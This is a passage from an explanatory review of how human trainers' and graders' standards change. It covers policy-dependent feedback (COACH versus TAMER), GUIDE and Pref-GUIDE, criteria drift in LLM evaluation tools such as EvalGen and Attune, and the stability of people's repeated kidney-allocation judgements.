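| Bad, so the dog improved | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright, so the dog stayed the same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so the dog got worse | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. The improving group differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue can't explain the result, because all the trainers had watched the same number of runs.

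The effect varied widely among trainers, though. Half of the improving group gave 24 or more, yet the group's mean was only 9.8, so the other half's feedback must have averaged below zero. Some trainers apparently did score the step against a fixed ideal. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. They also told the trainers what kind of dog to expect, which may have contributed to the effect as much as the two runs did.

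### Three patterns in how people train

In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues describe three training strategies that depend on the agent's policy. The strategies come from behaviour analysis, the branch of psychology behind much animal training.

- *Diminishing returns* means giving less and less praise for a good action as the agent adopts it. The trainer can gradually stop giving feedback and leave the agent to work.
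- In *differential feedback*, the size of the reward or punishment matches the size of the improvement or deterioration. This tells the agent which changes matter most.
- *Policy shaping* means praising an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punishing it once the agent can do better. The virtual dog's trainers did the first half of this.

All three follow from a quantity that reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage:

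A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one in that situation. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than what the agent does on average in that situation.

For example, suppose someone is training a robot dog to fetch a ball. Watching the ball is worth 1, chasing it 2, picking it up 5 and bringing it back 8. If the dog nearly always chases the ball, the average value of its actions is about 2, so picking the ball up earns about 5 − 2 = +3. If it chases half the time and picks the ball up the other half, the average is 3.5 and picking up earns +1.5. Once it always picks the ball up, the average is 5 and picking up earns 0. This decline in reward as the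 dog improves is called diminishing returns. Feedback is also differential, meaning that better actions earn more. For a dog that only chases, bringing the ball back earns +6, twice as much as picking it up. Once the dog always brings the ball back, only picking it up earns −3. This change from reward to punishment for the same action is an example of policy shaping.

The advantage only partly matches the feedback people gave the virtual dog. As it predicts, they praised the dog that improved and punished the one that got worse. It predicts zero feedback for the dog that stayed the same, but people clearly punished that dog, on average slightly more than the one that got worse. They may have lost patience with a dog that kept taking the detour. If so, they were comparing its behavior with the best route as well as with its own past behavior.

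### COACH

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", is the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. An ordinary actor-critic program has two parts. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. COACH leaves out the critic and uses the trainer instead. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe the change as a substitution. Where the standard formula for improving a policy contains the advantage, COACH has the human signal f:

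θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the agent's behaviour, α is the size of the learning step, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action just taken more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged.

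Suppose the robot dog picks the ball up 20% of the time and chases it the other 80%. Its average is 2.6, so picking the ball up earns +2.4. If the dog stores one preference number for each action and α is 0.5, a single update raises the probability of picking up from 20% to 63%. The changes shrink as the behaviour improves, because the average rises too. The next time the dog picks the ball up, the average is 3.9 and the feedback is only +1.1.

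In live training, people also react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. COACH therefore applies each piece of feedback to what the agent was doing a moment earlier, and gives progressively less credit to earlier actions.

### How praise can make a learner forget

A learner that treats feedback as a fixed score does poorly with a trainer who gives diminishing returns. Suppose the robot dog starts by watching the ball. It then tries chasing the ball and earns +1, and on the next throw it tries picking the ball up and earns +3. A TAMER-style learner now predicts +3 for picking up and +1 for chasing, so it picks the ball up every time. Its average is now 5, so the trainer gives 0 for each further success.

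The learner averages these zeros with the original +3, so its prediction falls to 1.5 after one zero, 1 after two, and 0.75 after three. This is now below the +1 for chasing, so the dog goes back to chasing. The trainer punishes this with −3, which lowers its prediction for chasing to −1, and the dog picks up the ball again. She has had to teach the same lesson twice, although the dog did nothing wrong. With COACH, the zeros change nothing and the dog keeps picking up the ball.

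A learner can ignore silence, as the original TAMER does in the pseudocode in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021). That solves only part of the problem, because weak praise also lowers an average. If the trainer gives +0.5 instead of 0, the dog still goes back to chasing, but after five successes instead of three.

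MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of forgetting on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they gave it many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted score for staying below the score for driving. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

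The researchers also used the robot to compare COACH and TAMER on five behaviours, such as following the ball or backing away from it. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. One of these required the robot to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, and it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball after learning about the cylinder. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, so the comparison shows how COACH performs with a trainer who teaches in the way it was designed for.

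Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. Their agent learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. To learn more from each piece of feedback, the software stores it and reuses it later. It corrects for changes in the agent's action probabilities since the feedback was given, but not for changes in the trainer's standard, so praise for a clumsy first attempt still counts as praise after the agent has improved. One remedy is to give older feedback less weight.

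### Which learner suits which trainer

MacGlashan and colleagues tested TAMER, COACH and Q-learning in a simulated grid, where the agent had to reach a goal by going round a row of penalty squares. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward and maximises the long-term total. A program gave the feedback in three styles. Task feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 on a penalty square and 0 elsewhere. Action feedback added +1 whenever the agent made the best move. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage.

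| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, unless feedback also reached earlier actions |
| Action | Failed | Best | Nearly as good |
| Improvement | Mostly struggled | Very poor at first, often good later | Best |

Each combination was run 99 times. With improvement feedback, TAMER's median result came close to COACH's after about ten attempts at the task, but in 29% of runs TAMER never reached the goal in 100 attempts. Q-learning still did badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs.

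Q-learning fails with action feedback for the same reason as in the basket problem. Walking to the goal takes nine good moves and earns at most 14 points. Stepping forward and back indefinitely earns a point every other move, or about 50 points in total, even after Q-learning discounts future rewards by 1% per step.

Shah and colleagues later analysed the theory for three kinds of trainer feedback: the immediate reward for each step, 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other, and the advantage. The original COACH can settle on poor behaviour with the first two because it ignores discounting, the rule that later rewards count for less. In their example, one route gives 4 points now and 10 a step later, while another gives 10 now. The first is better only if a reward one step away keeps more than 60% of its value, but COACH acts as if it kept all of it. Their variant, E-COACH, gives later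 updates in a run less weight. They prove that under all three kinds of feedback it converges to a policy that small changes can't improve, though this may not be the best policy possible.

The results for the other algorithms are less settled. TAMER does poorly with immediate rewards and well with right-or-wrong feedback. It had difficulty with advantage feedback in their grid, but in principle it could cope if its predictions kept up with the changing scores, because the best action always has the highest advantage. Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback in their simulation, though they have no proof that it works with the advantage. They argue that Q-learning learns the intended behaviour from right-or-wrong feedback, but their argument adds up feedback over an endless run. The earlier failure can still occur if the feedback stops at the goal, because an agent can then gain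 by never reaching it.

The proofs also assume a trainer who sticks to one kind of feedback and applies it consistently. A trainer who gives advantage feedback would have to know the agent's policy, but in practice she can only estimate it from what she has seen. COACH also cannot detect when a trainer has become harsher because she is tired, so it handles her punishment as if the agent had done something worse than usual.

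### GUIDE

TAMER and COACH are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still study live feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists interactive shaping by people as one of twelve families of methods that adapt the reward during training. Recent systems are meant to keep learning after the trainer has left. This requires a model of the trainer's judgements, so they have the same problem as TAMER when the trainer's scale changes.

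In *GUIDE* (2024), a person continuously rates an agent between −1 and 1 as it plays a game, and the software adds her ratings to the reward the game gives for success. It also stores the ratings and uses them to train a reward model that predicts the rating of any short clip. When she leaves, the model's predictions replace her ratings.

Fifty people trained agents for five minutes in *Bowling* and ten minutes each in *Find Treasure* and *Hide and Seek*, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Beforehand, they took six cognitive tests, such as aligning a ball by eye or clicking as soon as the screen turned green. The 15 people who scored highest on the tests trained better agents.

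### Pref-GUIDE

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, suspected that these trainers, like people who grade text, had changed their standards as the agents learned. A trainer may at first praise an agent in *Find Treasure* for exploring at all, but later expect it to head for the treasure. To check, they used an image-recognition network to map the clips, placing similar ones close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, though this was less obvious in *Bowling*. For one trainer, they also matched clips with similar ones from at least 100 time steps away and again found very different ratings.

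This shows that the ratings were inconsistent, but either noise or drift could explain that. Ji and Chen do not report whether later ratings of similar clips were consistently higher or lower than earlier ones.

Their remedy is to compare only ratings made close together in time. The software takes ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds, and turns their ratings into 45 pairwise comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. It then moves the ten-clip window forward by one clip and repeats. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from these comparisons.

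Suppose a trainer rates two clips 0.6 and 0.2 in the first minute. By the eighth minute she has become stricter by half a point, so she rates another pair of the same quality 0.1 and −0.3. A model trained on the raw ratings learns that the better clip from the eighth minute is worse than the weaker clip from the first. Comparing ratings only within each time window removes the shift, because the better clip is rated 0.4 higher in both.

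The same subtraction also handles policy-dependent feedback. If each rating is an advantage, the ratings of both clips in a pair have roughly the same V subtracted, so the difference between the ratings reflects the value of the actions. This fails when the agent's prospects change within five seconds, for instance because the treasure has just come into view.

Ten minutes of feedback at two clips a second gives 1,200 ratings, which are combined into almost 11,000 different pairs. Ji and Chen count this reuse as an advantage, but the pairs add no new judgements, and one careless rating affects up to 18 of them. Clips a few seconds apart tend to look alike, so many pairs teach the model little.

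### What the comparisons improved

Converting ratings into comparisons does not help much if the ratings are careless. Ji and Chen used the ratings already collected for GUIDE. They restarted each agent from the moment its trainer had left and let it learn from the new reward model for another 15 minutes in *Bowling* or 50 minutes in the other games. The agents of the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests beat GUIDE's in all three games, but across all 50 trainers, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE's in *Find Treasure*.

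The strongest evidence that the trainers' standards changed comes from a test in which Ji and Chen removed the window and compared clips from the whole session. The agents did worse, even though these clips differ more and comparing them should have been more useful if the standards had stayed the same. The agents also did worse without ties, which suggests that the smallest differences in rating were mostly noise. Neither result shows why the standards changed, because the agents were improving while the trainers were getting tired.

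To deal with careless trainers, Ji and Chen added a voting step. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and used every model to compare each pair of clips. If 40 models rate clip A higher, four rate clip B higher and six rate them equal, the pair gets the label 0.86, which is 40 votes plus six half-votes, divided by 50. A final reward model is trained on these labels. It produced better agents than GUIDE in every game, and did about as well with all 50 trainers as with the best 15. In *Find Treasure* and *Hide and Seek*, it also outperformed a reward that experts had designed by hand from distances and the area explored.

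Agents performed worse when the vote recorded only which clip won and not the size of the majority. In *Bowling*, pooling everyone's comparisons to train a single model worked better than voting, but it did not in the two harder games. Ji and Chen suspect that pooling mixes contradictory labels for similar clips.

They used the same five-second window and 5% margin for everyone, although some trainers probably change their standards faster than others or move the control less precisely. They suggest setting the window and margin for each person during a short warm-up.

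## Grading standards that change during grading

The trainers' standards seemed to change while their agents were learning. People's standards can also change in the half hour they spend grading a fixed set of outputs. The best-known account of this comes from a study of developers who were trying to automate their grading.

### EvalGen

A company that uses a language model to process thousands of messages can't read every output, so its developers write automatic checks. Some are short programs, such as one that counts words. Others instruct a second language model to read the output and mark it pass or fail. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out that the second model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the first, so someone has to verify the checks. They built a tool called EvalGen to help with this.

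GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and proposes criteria in plain English, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or down. EvalGen uses these grades to choose checks with high coverage (the share of bad outputs a check rejects) and a low false failure rate (the share of good outputs it rejects).

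Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. They worked with 100 tweets. GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people or other entities from each tweet and written a sentence about each one. Two participants graded five to ten outputs before looking at any criteria. The others started from criteria, mostly GPT-4's suggestions, and some regretted it. One said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

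Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any output with an extracted entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink the rule against hashtags after noticing that some outputs contained "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". Several went back and changed earlier grades.

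Grading standards can change during grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They write that "users need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps users define criteria". Their evidence is qualitative, since they watched people think aloud and did not count how many grades changed. The participants also weren't sure the finished checks reflected their grades. On a scale of 1 to 7, their ratings of this ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

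### Why the list can't come first

The argument has four steps:

1. To grade an output, a person needs some idea of what makes it good or bad.
2. She can't foresee every way an output might fail, so she discovers some of her requirements only when an output breaks them.
3. Grading therefore changes the criteria she is grading by.
4. A list of criteria written before any grading will be incomplete.

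The second step depends on the task. Someone checking sums can write down the whole standard in advance, but someone judging advice or style probably can't. It is also unclear whether the list of criteria settles after an hour or two. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it does, because people adapt their criteria to a particular model's outputs, which change with a new model or prompt. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as cases come in. Sessions of 40 minutes are too short to test this.

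When a grader adds a criterion partway through, her earlier grades can stop matching her standard. Suppose a developer grades replies that a language model has drafted for a bicycle shop, and her only criterion is that a reply answers the customer's question. The second reply says that the blue helmet is in stock and will arrive by Friday, so she gives it a thumbs up. The tenth answers the question but promises a full refund on a used bicycle, which the shop doesn't offer. She gives it a thumbs down and adds the criterion that replies must not make promises the shop hasn't authorised. The shop hadn't authorised delivery by Friday either, so the second reply fails the new criterion but is still recorded as a thumbs up.

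That outdated grade can lead EvalGen to reject a good check. Suppose she approved eight of the ten replies, including replies 2 and 5, which both contain unauthorised promises. A perfect check for such promises fails replies 2, 5 and 10. By her recorded grades, the check wrongly fails two of eight good replies, a false failure rate of 25%. The limit in the study was 20%, so EvalGen would reject the check. If she changes her grades for replies 2 and 5 to fail, six good replies remain and the check fails none of them.

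Fatigue and criteria drift can produce the same pattern in the data, with an annotator grading similar outputs differently at different times. If she has become tired, her early grades are more trustworthy, but if she has noticed something she cares about, her later grades are. Ji and Chen's method of comparing only ratings made close together removes a shift that affects every output equally. But a new criterion lowers the grades of only the outputs that break it, so comparisons from before and after the change will still contradict each other.

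Consistent grades can also hide changing standards. One of the nine participants twice gave a thumbs down to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A test–retest reliability check would count that consistency as reliability.

### Refining a standard or fitting it to the outputs

The participants may have relaxed the proper-noun rule because they realised it was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5-Turbo could manage. In the second case, their grades would resemble policy-dependent feedback, and a developer who kept relaxing her criteria to match the model would eventually approve a poor one.

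In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the criteria people write before seeing outputs from those they write afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. For each of three prompts, such as a request for advice on losing weight, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read answers from three language models and spent about 15 minutes adding to their criteria or revising them. Five language models also wrote criteria in the same two stages.

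People wrote roughly as many criteria after seeing the answers as before, but on different subjects. The dietitians' first criteria covered subjects such as protein, added sugar and safe rates of weight loss, and none concerned how easy the answer was to understand. After reading the answers, they added or revised an average of 4.2 criteria each on ease of understanding.

Some criteria added during grading look like real refinements. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian who considered them potentially harmful added a rule against both. Experts and lay people often added criteria in response to something wrong or missing in an answer, but the language models didn't.

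Other added criteria copied features of the answers on the screen. After reading an answer that opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice for the user, a dietitian required answers to give their verdict right away. Experts who had started with clinical or mathematical accuracy began to ask for encouragement after reading encouraging answers. The criteria of experts, lay people and language models became more alike. They had all seen the same three answers, so they may all have recognised good features, or the same examples may have swayed them all.

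Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the change is criteria drift and how much is overfitting, where criteria fit the examples at hand so closely that they fail on new ones. The rule against two named diets could be both, because it expresses a dietitian's real concern but would not exclude harmful diets with other names.

Their study can't settle the question because nobody spent the second 15 minutes thinking about the prompt without seeing any answers. Some of the new criteria may have come from the extra time alone. The researchers also did not test whether either set of criteria led to more reliable scores. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, and review outputs later if the budget allows. This conflicts with the advice to look at 20 examples first, though a developer who keeps both versions of the list can see which criteria the outputs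 prompted.

People can reword a grading standard without changing what they want. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which experts compared their opinions of a chatbot's answers with an automated judge's scores. Where the two differed, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. The experts may have wanted the same things throughout and only learned how explicitly they had to write them down.

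A grader's standard can also shift while the written criteria stay the same. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people looking for something rare usually become more reluctant to report it, but some experiments have found the opposite. Being told after each answer whether it was right can affect which way people shift. Someone grading chatbot answers may likewise treat a borderline fault differently once faults become rare.

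### Evidence that would separate the two

Regrading early items can test whether a new criterion applies beyond the case that prompted it. The bicycle shop's developer could grade the first ten replies again, in shuffled order and without seeing her old grades. If she rejects the second reply because of its promise about Friday, her new criterion covers more than the refund that prompted it. She might still be applying it only because she has just written it, so she would need to grade the replies again after she had stopped thinking about it.

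Regrading everything takes a lot of work, but software can do some of it. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes a method in which software finds the records that a revised definition might affect and relabels those where the new label is clear. People see only a selection of the ambiguous ones. For example, a program could apply a new word limit to every old reply, but a person would have to decide whether "we'll do our best to deliver by Friday" is a promise.

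A stronger test of overfitting would be to apply the old and new criteria to unseen outputs, preferably from a different model, and compare the results with overall judgements from experts who had seen neither list. If the new criteria fit those judgements better, the person has probably learned something general. If they fit better only on the outputs she had already seen, she has overfitted. In the user study for *Evalet* (2025), participants revised criteria to correct an automated judge's mistakes, and the researchers ran the revised criteria on a separate test set. This tested whether the corrections worked on new examples, but not whether participants were right to make them.

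A third design would give two groups outputs from different models, then have the groups swap outputs. If people are discovering what they care about, the two groups' criteria should become similar once both have seen all the outputs, but if the first examples swayed them, their criteria should remain different.

### Attune

Newer tools are designed for criteria that change. *iRULER* (2026), for instance, lets people get feedback on the rubric itself and revise it with the same tool they use to revise their writing. Attune, which Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who's Keeping Score?*, goes further by finding criteria in the data before the user has written any.

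Suppose a surgeon wants to score patient records from 1 to 4 for severity. A language model judges which patient is worse off in each of many pairs and gives its reasons. Attune merges similar reasons into a list of criteria, such as unresponsiveness or heavy bleeding. An optimisation program then assigns scores that contradict as few comparisons as possible. Some contradictions are unavoidable, because the model may judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Finally, Attune derives rules that describe each score group.

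The surgeon can edit the criteria and rules, drag a patient to another score or type a request. Attune turns each change into a constraint and rescores all the records, so a change she makes at the tenth patient also applies to the second. This solves only part of the problem of outdated grades, because scores she has set by hand stay fixed and Attune measures its accuracy against the scores she has marked as correct. If her standard changes, she has to find and revise those scores herself.

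Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with a program that automatically improves a scoring prompt. Both received the same kinds of feedback on 86 patient records, 500 student essays and 500 products from an online search. The percentages show how often each exactly matched the experts' score.

| Feedback | Patients: prompt | Patients: Attune | Essays: prompt | Essays: Attune | Products: prompt | Products: Attune |
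|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 36% | 60% | 12% | 18% | 54% | 56% |
| One example per score | 46% | 63% | 31% | 43% | 54% | 57% |
| True distribution of scores | 44% | 58% | 46% | 61% | 52% | 64% |
| Scoring rules | 78% | 86% | 41% | 58% | 56% | 62% |

Attune did better in every case, but some of the scores are low. About 52% of the essays had a true score of 4, so giving every essay a 4 would have beaten the prompt, whatever feedback the prompt was given, and would have beaten Attune when it had only a task description or examples. The researchers also translated the written rules into Attune's criteria by hand, which may have helped it. More importantly for criteria drift, the experts' scores were fixed, so the test measures how well Attune carries out instructions, not whether it helps people whose standards are changing.

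The user study addresses that question more directly. Eight people, including an emergency surgeon, a property lawyer and three teaching assistants, each used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes on a task from their field. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. The surgeon added age because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. After first inspecting the criteria, participants rarely returned to them and spent most of their time adjusting scores and rules. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control 4 out of 5.

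Seeing the range of the data early may have helped participants settle on criteria sooner. One teaching assistant said that graders can easily be harsh on the first few essays when they have no rubric or have one imposed on them. But participants may also have accepted a plausible list too readily. Some added a criterion, saw that no record met it, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete, when it showed only that their addition was irrelevant. Participants' standards may also have kept changing through the rules. One participant told Attune to give less weight to the number of examples in an essay and more to its reasoning, which changes the standard without changing the list of criteria.

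The starting point also depends on which language model makes the comparisons. When Chopra and colleagues repeated the process with four models, the criteria overlapped by 84% for patients but only 53% for essays. Much of the difference was in how finely the models divided similar ideas. The essay scores differed more, with an average agreement of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A teaching assistant using a different model would therefore have started with quite different scores to correct.

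## The same case judged again days or weeks later

The graders in those studies kept seeing new outputs, so their grades may have changed because the outputs differed. Showing a person the same case on another day removes that explanation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) did this with kidney transplant decisions, and *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) did it with ratings of research ideas. In both studies, people often judged the same case differently the next time. It is hard to tell whether they had changed their minds or had never been sure.

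### Choosing between two kidney patients

Keswani and colleagues asked members of the public which of two invented patients should have priority for the only available kidney. The screen listed eight facts about each patient: number of child dependents, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, past drinking, serious crimes, weight, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. A session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers planned five sessions per person, and the average gap between sessions was 45 hours.

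Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The software shuffled the order of the facts and switched the patients' sides at random to make the repeats harder to recognise. In one of the easy cases, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but all the other facts favoured B, who had waited six years longer and had two children and no criminal record. In one of the hard cases, each patient had the advantage on four facts. A had waited longer, could work more, had a healthier weight and had committed no crimes. B had more children, would gain more years of life, drank less and was less likely to reject the kidney.

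### How often people changed their answer

When a person chooses between the same two patients several times, her response stability is the share of her choices that go to the patient she picks more often. If she sees a case ten times and chooses patient A eight times, her stability for that case is 0.8. Stability can't fall below 0.5, because one of the two patients always gets at least half of her choices.

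Someone who answers by tossing a coin also scores well above 0.5 on average. Six tosses split three–three in only 20 of the 64 equally likely sequences. Averaged over all 64, the more frequent side gets 0.66 of the tosses. A person who attended three sessions saw each repeated case six times, so she would average 0.66 by choosing at random. Someone who attended all five would average 0.62.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often in the hard cases. A stability of 0.94 is close to perfect, but 0.80 is closer to the 0.66 of someone tossing a coin than to 1. A person who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, answering A eight times and B twice, would contradict herself about a third of the time if a developer asked her the same question on two different days, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs of her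 answers conflict.

A smaller study had already found that people change their answers mostly when the choice is close. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make similar decisions between two patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three repeated cases where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three divisive ones. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the divisive cases people took 11 to 14 seconds on average over an answer that went against their usual one, compared with 9 or 10 seconds otherwise. People also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

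Keswani and colleagues also found that choices were less stable on harder cases and among people whose choices depended on more of the eight facts. They conclude that the instability is more than random noise, because it depends on how people deliberate. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts the most errors on close calls even for a person whose values never change, so the link with difficulty doesn't show that the instability is more than noise.

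People are most likely to reverse their answers on hard cases, which also makes it harder to learn a person's values from her choices. Boerstler and colleagues point out that hard cases are the most informative about where she draws the line between two patients. A developer who favors them for that reason will collect more answers that she is likely to reverse.

### Whether the rule behind the answers changed

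Only six cases came back in every session, but the other answers can also reveal a change. For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues trained a small model to predict her choices from the facts about the patients. They then gave the models from two sessions the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often the predictions matched. Model stability corrects this count for chance:

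model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

A person can get a low value even if she never changed her rule, because 60 answers are too few to recover a rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a participant who always followed the same rule. She gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and then compared three more facts in a fixed order. Models trained on her separate sessions agreed on about 89% of pairs, compared with about 80% for models trained on a real person's separate sessions. So more than half of the disagreement between real people's sessions would have appeared even if those people had followed their rules perfectly.

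Boerstler and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to people changing how they decide, but a simpler possible explanation is that people waver in close calls. A person who wavers this way would produce somewhat different models from one session to the next, even if they always gave each fact the same weight. To rule this out, researchers would need to simulate a participant with fixed weights and unsteady answers, which neither kidney study does. Keswani and colleagues do not report a baseline for their measure of model stability.

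The time between sessions is a better clue, because ordinary noise should be as large after two days as after eight. Keswani and colleagues found that models from sessions further apart agreed less. The correlation was statistically significant but weak (−0.12), with time accounting for less than 2% of the variation in agreement. The correlation pools everyone's sessions, so it may partly arise because people who left longer gaps were less careful.

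The design allows a more direct test, which the paper does not report. Each repeated case appeared twice per session, so the researchers could compare how often people contradicted themselves within a session and between sessions. If people reverse their answers as often after ten minutes as after a week, noise is enough to explain the reversals.

Some people do change their minds about what matters, though. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by some of the same researchers, four participants reconsidered whether a fact was relevant while reasoning about it. Two of them changed their view of dependents when asked for their reasons. A record of their choices alone would show only that they had become inconsistent.

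### Simpler rules after more practice

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median of each measure. Answers and models were both relatively stable for 147 people and both relatively unstable for 153. The other 104 were above the median on one measure and below it on the other.

They also measured how complicated each person's rule was in each session. From the session's model they calculated w, the share of her decisions attributable to each of the eight facts, and then took the entropy of those shares:

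complexity = −Σ w ln w

If all eight facts count equally, the result is 2.08. If only two count, and count equally, it is 0.69, and if only one counts, it is 0.

People with stable answers tended to judge in less complex ways from session to session, whether or not their models were stable, and came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. The correlations between complexity and session number were modest, at −0.23 and −0.19. People with unstable answers used more facts and kept using them.

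Developers who graded chatbot outputs did the opposite and kept adding criteria. The task may explain the difference, because a new output can reveal a type of fault the grader had never considered, while the kidney participants saw all eight facts from the first comparison and could only decide which to ignore.

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the simpler rules. People may have become tired and looked only at the fact they cared about most, or they may have worked out what they really thought. Which of two conflicting judgements a system should follow depends on which explanation is right, but the choices would look the same under both. Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them, but these ratings do not settle the question either. The people with the most stable answers reported being influenced by more facts than their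 choices reflected. They may have stopped attending to things they still cared about, or they may have reported whatever sounded relevant.

The researchers say that the 153 people who were unstable on both measures made significant updates to the importance of different facts. Their evidence is that a running total of the changes in each person's weights rose strongly over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But a running total of squared changes can only go up, so much of that correlation comes from how the total is calculated. Random answers would also make the weights in the fitted models jump around and spread over many facts. These people answered faster than the group with unstable answers but stable models, which fits carelessness at least as well as a change of values. The researchers also mention more random responding as a possible reason.

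### How instability affects predictions

A system trained on a person's choices predicts their later choices less accurately if the person is unstable. Keswani and colleagues tested three prediction methods. Two trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, and one of these used the Bradley–Terry model. The third fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model, on everyone's answers. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was smallest for GPT-2, but only because it did worse than the individual networks for every group.

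Some errors in predicting a person's judgments are unavoidable. If a person gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will still be wrong the other 20% of the time, and retraining it on her newer choices will not help.

If people's values drift, errors should increase with time since training. The researchers tested this by training a model on one session and using it to predict answers in later ones. In their regression for models trained on the first session, the error rate for stable people rises from about 15% at the tenth question after that session to 17% at the 240th. For people who are unstable on both measures, it rises from about 27% to 31%. The gap between the groups is therefore about 12 points almost immediately, and it grows by only two points over the following week or so. For the unstable group, the increase over time was also significant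 with models trained on the third and fourth sessions, but not with those trained on the second.

Drift probably exists in these data, but it causes far fewer errors than the inconsistency present from the start. The study covers little more than a week, and drift could have a larger effect over months.

### The people who stopped coming back

Of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis includes only the 404 of them who completed at least three valid sessions. Of these, 318 completed at least four sessions and 132 completed all five.

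People who return for a third session of hypothetical kidney decisions are probably more conscientious than those who leave after one. The researchers also discarded any session with a failed attention check. Both filters are sensible in a study of moral values, but they probably make the remaining participants look more stable than ordinary annotators.

Dropout could also look like a change over time. Average complexity is calculated from all 404 people in the first session but from at most 132 in the fifth. If people with complicated rules were more likely to leave, the average would fall even if nobody simplified their rules. Analyzing only the 132 people who finished would rule this out, but the results would then apply to an even more selected group.

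To classify people by model stability, the researchers add up the stability between each pair of consecutive sessions. As printed, the formula has four terms for a person who attended five sessions and only two for a person who attended three, so people who missed sessions would tend to score lower and count as unstable. The researchers do not explain how they allowed for this.

### One research idea, rated twice

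Developers of AI systems that propose research ideas often tune the systems to match scientists' ratings. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether those ratings would still hold a few weeks later.

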